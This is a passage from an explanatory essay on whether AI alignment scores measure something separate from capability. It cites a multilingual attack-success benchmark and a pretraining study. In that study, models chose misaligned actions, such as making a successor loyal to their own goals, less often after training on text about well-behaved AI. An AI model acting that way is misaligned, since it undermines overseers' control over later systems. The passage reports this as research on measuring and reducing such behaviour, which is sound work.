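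*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how pooling results across models and languages can create an apparent link between capability and safety. Across ten models and ten languages, attacks succeeded less often where general-knowledge scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so a model's relatively high knowledge score in a particular language barely predicted its safety in that language.

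### Changing one quality at a time

Experiments can avoid these problems by training copies of the same model differently. One copy could receive extra training in mathematics and science that includes nothing about how an assistant should behave. If its alignment score rose, the alignment test would depend at least partly on ability. Another copy could be trained not to deceive. If its alignment score rose while its capability scores stayed the same, the test would be measuring something that capability benchmarks do not.

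Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of the second kind in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. Average performance on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

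The researchers had written the extra text around those same scenarios, but the rate of misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no extra text. The difference persisted after both models received the same chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra text.

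This result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that an alignment score can change almost independently of capability. But the models chose between written descriptions of actions, and models' stated choices often differ from what they do. A further experiment could randomly assign people to one of the two copies and measure how they fared. In the medicine example, patients would ask their assigned copy how to stop taking the medicine, and researchers would compare the two groups' health six months later. Since the copies would be almost equally capable, better health among patients assigned the copy with the higher alignment score would show that the training behind that score had benefited them.
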